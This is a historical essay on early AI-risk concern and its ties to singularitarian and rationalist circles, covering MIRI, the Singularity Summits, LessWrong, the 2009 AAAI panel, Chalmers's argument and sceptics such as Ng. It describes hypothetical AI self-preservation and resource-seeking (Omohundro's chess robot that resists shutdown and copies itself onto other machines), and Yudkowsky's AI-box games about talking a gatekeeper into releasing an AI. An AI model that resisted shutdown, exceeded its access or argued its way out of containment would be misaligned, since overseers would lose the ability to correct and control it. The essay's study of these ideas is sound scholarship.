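# The stigma of early AI risk concern's ties to singularitarian and rationalist culture

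## Who first warned about advanced AI, and in what company

For decades a small number of people have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and might even cause human extinction. Between about 2000 and 2014, most of the people who made this argument were futurists, philosophers, self-taught programmers and a few wealthy donors, rather than AI researchers. They met on mailing lists about overcoming human biology, at a yearly conference on the "Singularity", and later on LessWrong, a website about how to reason better. Most AI researchers ignored the warning and some mocked it. People still disagree about whether those researchers had good technical reasons or did not want to associate with the people giving the warning.

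Concern about advanced AI has more conventional origins than its ties to singularitarian and rationalist culture suggest. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines might at some stage take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose we did not quite intend. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design still better ones. Good called this the intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine more likely than not to arrive before 2000, and wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In *The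 Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and listed physical extinction among the possible outcomes.

### The argument in brief

The argument that advanced AI could be dangerous doesn't assume that the machine is malicious or conscious. People give a capable system a goal, but the goal is incomplete because nobody can write down everything that people care about. Whatever the goal is, the system will achieve less of it if it is switched off, and usually more of it with extra money, energy or computers. A system that plans well will therefore tend to resist shutdown and gather resources, at people's expense when they are in the way, even if no programmer asked it to.

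The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a robot built to play good chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that a nine-year-old nephew easily understood the logic. Omohundro had already used the example in a 2008 conference talk, available as Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009). In that version, the robot also breaks into other machines to copy itself.

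In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) summarised Omohundro's view that self-improving systems would act as ultra-rational economic agents, with drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Someone who doubts that real systems will pursue goals so relentlessly can accept the logic of the chess robot and still reject the conclusion. The argument does not depend on any particular date, brain implants or immortality, but its early audience usually encountered it alongside those ideas.

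### Three meanings of "singularity"

A singularity, in this context, is a point at which machine intelligence changes the world too fast or too deeply for anyone to foresee. People meant different things by the word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who became the best known of those who warned early about advanced AI, sorted its users into three schools. Each school had a modest core claim, and some members added a stronger one.

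Yudkowsky (2007) places the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the "accelerating change" school. Its basic claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the coming decades will bring more change than the same number of past decades. Its stronger claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive.

The event horizon is Vinge's idea, with the image taken from black holes. You would have to play at a chess champion's level to know where the champion will move. The strong version of the idea is that nobody can predict anything about a world run by minds smarter than ours.

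Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. In the strong version of this view, self-improvement works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each gain in intelligence triggering on average more than one further gain of similar size. The process then quickly reaches superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field.

Yudkowsky complained that people mixed the three together even though their strong claims conflict. A forecaster who extends today's trend lines to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is describing a period that the event horizon claim says is supposed to be unknowable. The forecast also contradicts the explosion claim, because an explosion would outpace the old trend.

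An invitation to speak at a 2009 conference revived the philosopher David Chalmers's interest in the subject. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which AI designers merely get faster. If computing speed doubles every two years of design work, and the designers run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on. Speed would then pass every finite limit within four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers noted, but perhaps not a very large increase. A machine could become faster without becoming any better at design, so an argument for one explosion is not by itself an argument for the other.

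Only the intelligence explosion bears closely on the risk argument, because it gives a reason to expect that people will have little time to correct mistakes. Outsiders seldom distinguished it from the other meanings of "Singularity". With some exasperation, Yudkowsky listed a fourth meaning that he thought readers picked up from blog posts about newspaper articles, in which some nerds expect an unspecified huge nerd thing and it is all "geek religion". The science journalist John Horgan used similar language in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, where he wrote of a Singularity "cult" and repeated the phrase "rapture of the geeks".

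### Kurzweil's curves and dates

The best-selling version of the idea appeared in a transhumanist book, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. Kurzweil described the human body as frail and "version 1.0", and promised that people would live as long as they wanted. He divided the history of the universe into six epochs, ending with one in which the universe "wakes up". He used "singularitarian" for anyone who understood the Singularity and had thought through what it meant for their own life, but the word more often means someone who expects a singularity and thinks people should work to bring it about or make it go well.

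His method was to extend exponential trends. People intuitively expect change to continue at its present rate, he argued, while technology grows exponentially. He compared it to lily pads that cover less than one per cent of a pond, too little to worry its owner, but cover all of it seven doublings later. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of 2000.

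The date of 2045 comes from an extrapolation of computing hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) sets out step by step:

- All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
- In the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That makes a billion such purchases, or 10²⁶ in total, so each year's new machines will roughly equal humanity.
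- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ on its own. Each year's new machines will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and Kurzweil put the Singularity there.

The calculation gives no reason for setting the threshold at a billion. AI Impacts pointed out that if machines equal to all of humanity appeared every year in the 2030s, it would be strange for the disruption to wait another decade. Kurzweil did accept that hardware was not enough. He expected researchers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, using scanning methods that were also improving exponentially. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Chalmers disagreed with him about software. He thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide. He would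 have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half. Kurzweil kept both of his dates in a sequel published in 2024.

Kurzweil also attributed experts' disagreement with him to "scientist's pessimism." He thought they were so immersed in the difficulties of a current problem that they forgot how much better future tools would be. A fair example was the biochemists who, in 1990, doubted that anyone could sequence the human genome in fifteen years. But this explanation fits experts who are right about the difficulties as well as it fits those who are wrong.

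### An institute that changed its mind

Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast. On 1 January 2000, aged twenty, he announced "The Plan to Singularity", a scheme to reach the singularity through open-source AI development. Yudkowsky (2000) gave a target date of 2010, provided work started promptly. That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The organisation, which has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In September 2000 the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More asked on a mailing list whether the new institute meant to do research or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence."

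Over the next three years he came to think that a superintelligence would not automatically share human morality, and that someone would have to work out how to make it do so. The change was less abrupt than the slogans suggest, since the institute's first tax filings already gave its mission as creating a "Friendly" self-improving AI, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. But the institute did move most of its research to the problem now called alignment. A later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

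Outsiders could easily miss the institute's turn toward worrying about AI. It sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual meeting in 2004 and 2005, and gave a talk at a life-extension conference on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Its website was also slow to change. In April 2006, a reader named Kip Werking commented on *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* (2006), a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, that the institute's members seemed far too sure of a happy outcome. Michael Anissimov, the institute's advocacy director, replied that everyone there was "horribly afraid" of disaster. Werking then quoted the institute's own site, which still gave its mission as to "accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". An insider conceded that some of the pages were four or five years out of date. Werking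 knew the movement well enough to argue with its staff, so a computer scientist who only glanced at the website would have been even less likely to learn that the institute was worried.

### The Singularity Summits

The institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, started the Singularity Summit in 2006. It ran every year until 2012, at first in the San Francisco area and later alternating between there and New York. Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the first summit, which was free. Its co-sponsors included Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website, a biotechnology company and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, according to a press release that Yudkowsky (2006) shared in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. More than 1,800 people filled the seats and another 1,000 went on a waiting list, according to a blogger quoted in Fight Aging!'s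 *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. Bailey counted about 600 people in 2007. In 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498, and more than 800 people came.

Established researchers also spoke at these gatherings. The speaker lists on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page include Sebastian Thrun, then head of Stanford's AI laboratory, who spoke about self-driving cars in 2006. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the standard AI textbook, spoke in 2007 and 2012. Rodney Brooks, Cynthia Breazeal, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Terry Sejnowski and Melanie Mitchell each spoke once. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg appeared in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

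They shared the stage with Aubrey de Grey on defeating ageing, Eric Drexler on nanotechnology, Randal Koene on copying brains into computers, and the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov on a project named "Immortality 2045". Some speakers proposed very short timetables. Ben Goertzel, who was the institute's director of research for a time, gave a 2007 talk titled "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". At the same meeting, the entrepreneur Peter Voss said that AI would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five.

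Doubters also spoke. The environmentalist Bill McKibben attacked the "immortalists" by video link in 2006, and one blogger in the audience thought the speakers most hostile to technological change drew the loudest applause. Norvig told the 2007 audience that world economic growth and life expectancy showed no sign of accelerating. Kurzweil replied that he was talking about information technology, and that growth figures don't reflect how much better products have become.

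The programmes contained little of the warning itself. Of the 21 sessions MIRI lists for 2010, one mentions friendly AI in its title, and its speaker made humanlike robots. Three have titles about ageing, regeneration or the boundary between life and death. Omohundro and Yudkowsky did lay out the danger in 2007, but a researcher who attended in most years, or read about the event in a newspaper, would have come away thinking mainly of Kurzweil. In *Machine Intelligence*, a report on the New York meeting, Myers (2009) described the "wild applause" that met Kurzweil and quoted the institute's president, Michael Vassar, as saying that people after the Singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are today.

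### LessWrong

The third gathering place, LessWrong, grew out of Yudkowsky's search for recruits. In 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed extremely bright programmers, and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. The book turned into several years of blog posts on cognitive bias, probability, morality and AI, known as the Sequences. He first wrote them for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started in 2006, and in February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong as a community site. The movement around it, the rationalist community, set out to reason better and also worried about AI. The institute used the site to find recruits, and said so in its own account of its work in 2009, according to Timelines.

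Much about this world looked odd to academics. Its leading thinker, Yudkowsky, had no degree and published mostly on his own websites. To test whether people could keep a dangerous AI locked up, he played the AI in typed conversations with a volunteer "gatekeeper" whose job was to refuse to release it. In three games between 2002 and 2005, the gatekeeper let him out. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret, so nobody else could examine how he had done it or judge what the games showed about human weakness. Several of the institute's larger donors first heard of it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long serial he wrote from 2010 to 2015. The novelist Greg Egan put a lightly disguised version of the scene into *Zendegi* (2010), including a website called Overpowering Falsehood and a Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project.

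Yet some of this scene's ideas reached the profession. Norvig and Stuart Russell cited Yudkowsky and mentioned friendly AI in the 2009 edition of their textbook, from which a large share of the world's AI students learned the subject.

### The field that heard the warning

AI researchers had made grand predictions of their own. In 1965, the year of Good's article, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Results fell short. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council a damning review of the field, and British funders withdrew from most of it. American military funders cut back at about the same time. Funding recovered in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, but fell again late in the decade when these proved brittle and expensive to maintain.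 Researchers call such periods AI winters. People who had lost grants and students in them learned to promise little and to name their work after the technique they used.

Around 2012, as deep learning began to succeed, people in the field still mostly described their work as machine learning or pattern matching. "AI" meant a science-fiction machine as smart as a person, and using the term made a researcher seem unserious. Even Vinge, who predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, had conceded that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years.

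When Myers asked Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, about the Singularity in 2009, Rabkin replied that human-comparable AI was really hard, that nobody was close to it, and that no colleague had ever mentioned the subject. Omohundro remembered audience members standing up at his lectures, red in the face and shouting. Rabkin was one student and Omohundro an interested party, but their accounts suggest different reactions. Rabkin gave a technical judgement, and the colleagues' silence might have come from that same judgement or from embarrassment. The shouting is harder to explain if people merely thought the question was premature.

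According to the social explanation, researchers rejected AI risk because of who raised it and because agreeing would have hurt their own standing. The idea was stigmatized by its association with immortalists, science fiction and past hype, so few people examined the argument on its merits.

According to the substantive explanation, researchers rejected AI risk because they found the arguments weak, premature or impossible to work on. They knew how little their systems could do, and would have responded in much the same way if a colleague had given the warning.

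## How academics received the singularity idea before 2013

Before 2013, only a few academics publicly explained what they thought of the singularity, and those who did often mixed criticism of the arguments with remarks about the people making them. The silence of the others doesn't show whether they found the argument weak or its advocates embarrassing.

### Hofstadter and Thrun at the first Summit

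Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, gave the idea more attention than most academics of his standing. He organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. At the 2006 Singularity Summit he gave a talk titled "Trying to Muse Rationally about the Singularity Scenario". In an interview with *American Scientist* the next year, he called the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas", and said the rubbish was hard to separate from the good ideas because both men were smart.

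Hofstadter mainly disagreed with singularitarians about timing. He told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that life and intelligence were far more complex than they seemed to believe, and that he doubted the singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries. If it did happen, he thought humans might well go extinct. He had spent years sharing stages with the people he was criticising, so embarrassment about being associated with them is unlikely to explain his doubts.

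Sebastian Thrun is a less informative case. His talk was mostly about the robot car with which his team had won a 132-mile desert race in October 2005. His attendance suggests that the other participants did not put him off, at least at an event on his own campus, but not that he agreed with them. Two years later he joined a panel that considered the singularity directly.

### The AAAI panel

That panel was the field's closest thing to an official response. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned it in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI researchers, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the chairs. Among them were Thrun, the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell, the cognitive scientist Margaret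 Boden, and both Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became prominent critics of worries about AI. Nobody from the Singularity Institute was a member. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

The panel's members talked by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. They worked in three groups: one on the pace and control of AI, one on shorter-term problems, and one on ethics and law. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

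The panel's recommendations on these long-term questions were in tension. The group on pace and control wanted AI scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". But the panel also agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some members wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly and distinguish its possible forms, so that researchers could better judge the likelihood and risks of each, which suggests that these members thought the idea worth discussing.

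The shorter-term proposals covered privacy, machines that explain their reasoning, smooth handovers between automated systems and people, and defences against malware that learns. The group on ethics and law considered who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw, and how people respond to machines that seem to have feelings.

Horvitz and Selman gave little argument for the scepticism. They suggested sharing with outsiders the rationale for scientists' "overall comfort", but did not give it. They came closest by comparing AI with biology in 1975, when biologists had just learned to modify genes and had recently halted some of their own experiments. AI, by contrast, had progressed gradually, at a pace its own scientists called somewhat disappointing. This is a technical reason, but it concerns when trouble might arrive rather than whether a very capable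 system would be safe.

The chairs' description of the worry fits the social explanation better. They attributed it to lay people, science-fiction writers and futurists, and traced the fear of losing control to popular novels and movies. The only writers they named in this connection were Kurzweil, as the leading utopian voice, and Isaac Asimov. They had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but mentioned neither Good nor Omohundro, whose arguments were not based on film plots. The *New York Times* headlined its story "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", so newspaper readers may have thought the panel itself was worried.

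Selman's slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, describe the warnings as coming "from outside AI" and say the panel found them too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. Both points appear in one parenthesis, so it is unclear whether the panel would have thought the same warnings alarmist from a colleague. The chairs had expected to issue a final report, but three years later they were still reprinting the interim one, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), in an academic volume on the singularity. Horvitz continued to pursue the subject, and *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces a new long-running study of AI's effects on society back to the panel.

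### Chalmers restates the argument

By 2010, David Chalmers was one of the best-known living philosophers of mind and had little reason to fear the association. He had begun thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory, and first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. In his 2010 paper, he wrote that the subject ought to interest philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, but that most discussion had taken place outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He guessed that academics had resisted the idea because of its highly speculative flavour, and he thought their resistance was a shame.

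Chalmers offered this guess with a "perhaps" and gave no evidence for it. It also fits both of the rival explanations, because calling a claim speculative can mean that nobody knows how to test it, which is a fair reason to leave it alone, or that it sounds speculative in a way that embarrasses people. Chalmers thought earlier writers were partly to blame. He later said that their discussions were "often in non-academic forums and often in non-rigorous ways", and that he had wanted to make the argument clear enough that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise they rejected.

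He used "AI" for machines of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for machines above that level, and "AI++" for machines as far above the smartest human as humans are above a mouse. The argument then runs:

- There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
- So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

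"Before long" means roughly within centuries, and "soon after" within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to make more intelligent ones, such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to build successors.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it on a computer. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers should be able to produce it too. For the second premise, he argued that people will probably build AI by a method they can improve, as they improve most technologies, and that a modest improvement would take AI past the human level.

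The third premise assumes the most. Chalmers supposed that a more intelligent system is also proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He imagined a series of machines, each building the next, in which every machine is more intelligent than its predecessor by at least a fixed positive amount δ. After *n* generations the total gain is at least *n* × δ, which exceeds any given level if *n* is large enough. Without the fixed minimum, the conclusion does not follow. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, the machines improve forever but never gain more than 20 points in total. The philosopher David Thorstad has since disputed the assumption that the gains are sustained.

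Chalmers then asked how people could survive the result. He considered developing such systems inside a simulated world with no way out, and giving them human values before they became too powerful. He thought a system with the wrong values would probably bring disaster.

### Pigliucci's scorn and Hanson's shrug

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science, heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York in 2009 and wrote a furious blog post the next day. He made fun of Chalmers's haircut twice and complained that Chalmers read too much science fiction and had ended up "sounding more cuckoo than trekkie fans".

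The post also raised real objections. Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had extrapolated from the growth of computing power, which is a poor way to predict anything whose causes nobody understands. He pointed out that computers were already much faster than brains but nowhere near intelligent. He said that Chalmers had not defined AI, AI+ or AI++, and had left it to the audience to show why the premises were false. Since a "defeater" could be almost anything, he thought the argument amounted to claiming that something is true unless something proves it false. He also said that people could deal with the danger by unplugging the machines.

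Some of these criticisms miss Chalmers's written argument. His paper defines the three levels relative to human beings and does not depend on hardware trends. (Chalmers denied in the discussion that he had extrapolated, though Pigliucci's colleagues remembered Chalmers using the word several times.) The suggestion to unplug the machine does not answer Omohundro's point that a chess robot would have a reason to prevent this. The complaint about defeaters is better, because Chalmers allowed so many of them that it is hard to say what would count against his argument.

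Pigliucci also wrote that the talk was the sort of thing that "gives philosophy a bad name". As a fellow philosopher, he could worry about Chalmers harming the field's reputation without looking up the Singularity Institute. He would presumably blame the damage on a famous philosopher making a bad argument. His post mixes ridicule and objections in the same paragraphs, and readers can't tell which came first in his mind.

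Robin Hanson, the economist who had started the blog where Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, agreed with Chalmers's conclusion but found it too weak to be interesting. He argued that human capacities had been growing for a very long time, and at an increasing rate. The population of foragers doubled about every hundred thousand years and that of farmers about every thousand years, while the industrial economy doubled about every fifteen years. If a new era brought a similar jump in growth rate, the economy might double every few months. Average IQ scores had also risen by about three points a decade. Hanson thought these trends alone were enough reason to expect superintelligence within centuries.

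Hanson treated the danger as an old one too. Older generations have always worried that younger ones will neglect them or abandon their values, and he thought well-enforced retirement and inheritance contracts were a safer remedy than trying to prove that every future machine would have good values. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timescale. IQ gains of three points a decade would add up to 90 points in three hundred years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. Hanson belonged to the same circles as Yudkowsky, so his disagreement can't have come from distaste for them.

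### Twenty-six commentaries

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the paper, including Hanson's. The contributors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. In his reply, Chalmers sorted the articles by attitude and noted which sceptics had addressed the premises.

| Attitude to a singularity | Articles | Engagement with the argument, among sceptics |
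|---|---|---|
| Think it likely | about 4 | |
| Lean that way, or discuss it sympathetically | about 11 | |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | All three at least a little |
| Wholeheartedly sceptical | about 7 | Three in detail, four hardly at all |

Six of the eight AI researchers were in the two favourable groups, but that does not make them typical of the field. The eight included Kurzweil, whom Chalmers counted as an AI researcher, and Ben Goertzel, the Singularity Institute's former director of research. People who care about a subject are also more likely to write about it.

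The sceptics who did engage raised substantive objections. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had ruled this out by requiring a minimum gain at each step, but accepted that a critic could still deny that real machines would achieve it. Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a fundamentally more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which would leave plenty of room for greater intelligence within it.

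Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, thought his knowledge of existing systems suggested that human-level AI was far off. Chalmers agreed that this knowledge might count against predictions of AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but thought it was little evidence about what would happen over centuries. His long timescale made the argument easier to defend but also easier to put aside, because a working scientist could accept every premise and see no reason to do anything differently.

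McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought other problems deserved attention more than the singularity did. McDermott named environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and Dennett named dependence on the internet. Chalmers said that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify a hundred people thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands free to work on the internet and millions on the environment. Only three of the 26 articles dealt mainly with how to make a singularity go well. Chalmers's standing won the idea serious discussion, but his commentators wrote much more about whether a singularity would happen than about the danger.

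### The letters from LessWrong

AI researchers could shun the group warning about AI risk only if they had heard of it, so it matters how many had. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member, began writing to AI researchers and other experts with questions about the risks. His letter, reproduced in LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, described the project as an informal interview for a community blog. He asked when machines would match people at science and programming, whether such a machine could improve itself to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or five years, and how likely it was to cause human extinction.

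Kruel published answers from 37 people, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Twenty gave full forecasts for human-level AI, with median dates of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. Most respondents still thought extinction implausible, so their objection can't have been only that human-level AI was far off. However, the sample leans towards optimists about AI progress, since AI Impacts classed ten of the 27 people with usable forecasts as researchers working on general AI.

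Their reasons varied. William Uther said it was not hard to build in an off switch. He argued that a laboratory of fifty researchers is arguably smarter than one human, and asked why laboratories had not already designed ever smarter laboratories in a runaway process. He did think the safety question was worth the time of a small number of researchers. Pei Wang compared the demand for provably friendly AI to asking the Wright brothers to prove that aeroplanes were safe before building one. Both answers appear in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*. Pat Hayes put the chance of extinction at zero and called the whole idea ludicrous. He said the popularity of the singularity made people overestimate the danger.

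Nils Nilsson, a founder of the field, looked at LessWrong and called its goals "extremely important" in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*. He gave an even chance that machines would do about 80% of human jobs by 2050, and a 90% chance that they would then become superhuman within five years. But he put the risk of extinction from AI during the century at 0.01%. He wanted a little more money for safety work immediately, and much more as the technology got closer. Nilsson accepted the fast improvement that the AAAI panel had doubted, and he was plainly willing to be associated with LessWrong.

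Kruel did not routinely ask people whether they had heard of the Singularity Institute (SI), so his interview series has no count of those who had. In a comment under one set of interviews, he wrote that many respondents were familiar with the idea of making AI non-dangerous and that "some even heard about SI". One respondent teased him for leaving out paperclips, a reference to the favourite example in Yudkowsky's circle of a machine that pursues a trivial goal at humanity's expense. Alan Bundy knew the worry from his public debates with the roboticist Kevin Warwick. David Plaisted had long wondered about such questions and was surprised that others were not more concerned, but he found the problems of AI so hard that he was not worried yet.

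In June 2011 Kruel also paraphrased replies from several people who did not want their names published. One already knew the institute and thought its people were well-meaning, thoughtful and highly intelligent, but naïve about the nature of human thinking. These replies appear in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where Schmidhuber said that some AI researchers were interested in the risks but most "don't think it's relevant right now".

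Most of the experts Kruel had written to by then had not answered. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the first person he approached, never did. Several LessWrong readers feared that unsolicited letters from a layman would put researchers off the subject. Some other readers probably also did harm with their comments on the published answers, which were so dismissive that one respondent complained, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot."

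Other testimony from 2011 also suggests that many scientists simply had not encountered the argument. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) is a friendly post by a physicist who had just heard Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the Singularity Institute, warn a conference in Copenhagen about superhuman AI. The physicist admits to not knowing much about the topic. Tallinn said in an interview published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues".

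Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, was one developer aware of them. Tallinn quoted him as telling an Oxford conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!"

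## What Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni said, and how they were answered

By 2015 people well outside singularitarian circles were repeating the warning. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all said publicly that advanced AI could be dangerous. Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Reporters wanted to know what AI researchers thought, and two former members of the 2009 AAAI panel became the best-known sceptics. Andrew Ng had taught machine learning at Stanford, had helped create the Google Brain project, and was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle.

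### From Mars to Alpha Centauri

Ng's most famous remark compares worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He had given most of his reasons earlier, in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks* (Garling, 2015), an interview from 2 February. When Garling asked whether AI was a potential threat, Ng replied by email that the fears about "evil killer robots" were overblown. He said that software was becoming more intelligent, but that this did not mean it was about to become sentient. He thought the hype distracted people from technology's effect on work, such as the 3.5 million American truck drivers whose jobs self-driving vehicles might affect.

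Ng made the Mars comparison later that month in an interview with the news site Fusion, now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. The robotics editor Siegel (2015) linked to it on 27 February in *The case against killer robots*. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, people might have colonised Mars and be dying of pollution there, and somebody might ask how he could fail to care about them. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but he did not know how to do anything useful about it.

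The interviewer asked what would happen in forty years if computers kept getting faster. Ng answered that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He said translation programs had already processed far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people. He concluded that people must learn very differently. The interviewer pointed out that this did not answer the question about forty years.

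Ng shortened the comparison as he repeated it. At an Nvidia conference in March 2015, he said there could be "a race of killer robots in the far future", but that he didn't work on the problem for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Montgomery (2023) quotes this wording in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*. The shorter version dropped the dying colonists and partly replaced "work on" with "worry about". In the Fusion interview, Ng was explaining how he chose to spend his own time, whereas the shorter version sounds more like a judgement on anyone who is concerned.

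In September, Ng gave a fuller technical reason for considering the talk of killer robots and superintelligence overblown. He told Harris (2015), in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*, that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning. In supervised learning, a program learns from many examples of an input paired with the right output, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, to predict the output for new inputs. People also learn in many other ways, but programs that tried to discover things from unlabelled data were rudimentary, and Ng thought nobody had yet found the right ideas for them. He guessed that fear of superintelligence had just passed its peak.

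In December 2015 Ng spoke about general AI at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which almost 4,000 people attended in Montreal that year. Krakovna's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015) describes a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society, which Krakovna had helped to organise. There Ng changed his comparison from overpopulation on Mars to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the sun. According to *The AI Wars* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that distributed Musk's money, he compared the worry to the difficulties of travelling to Alpha Centauri. It adds that Ng and Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, both raised the possibility of another AI winter.

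According to Krakovna, Ng also told the symposium that long-term safety research was not his cup of tea but that someone should be working on it. This is much milder than his joke about Alpha Centauri suggests. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports similar remarks from a business conference in San Francisco in March 2016. Ng, who had already sat on AAAI's committee on the subject, said there that he did not object to such committees but did not want to sit on one. He expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years and suggested a basic income, or paying people to study.

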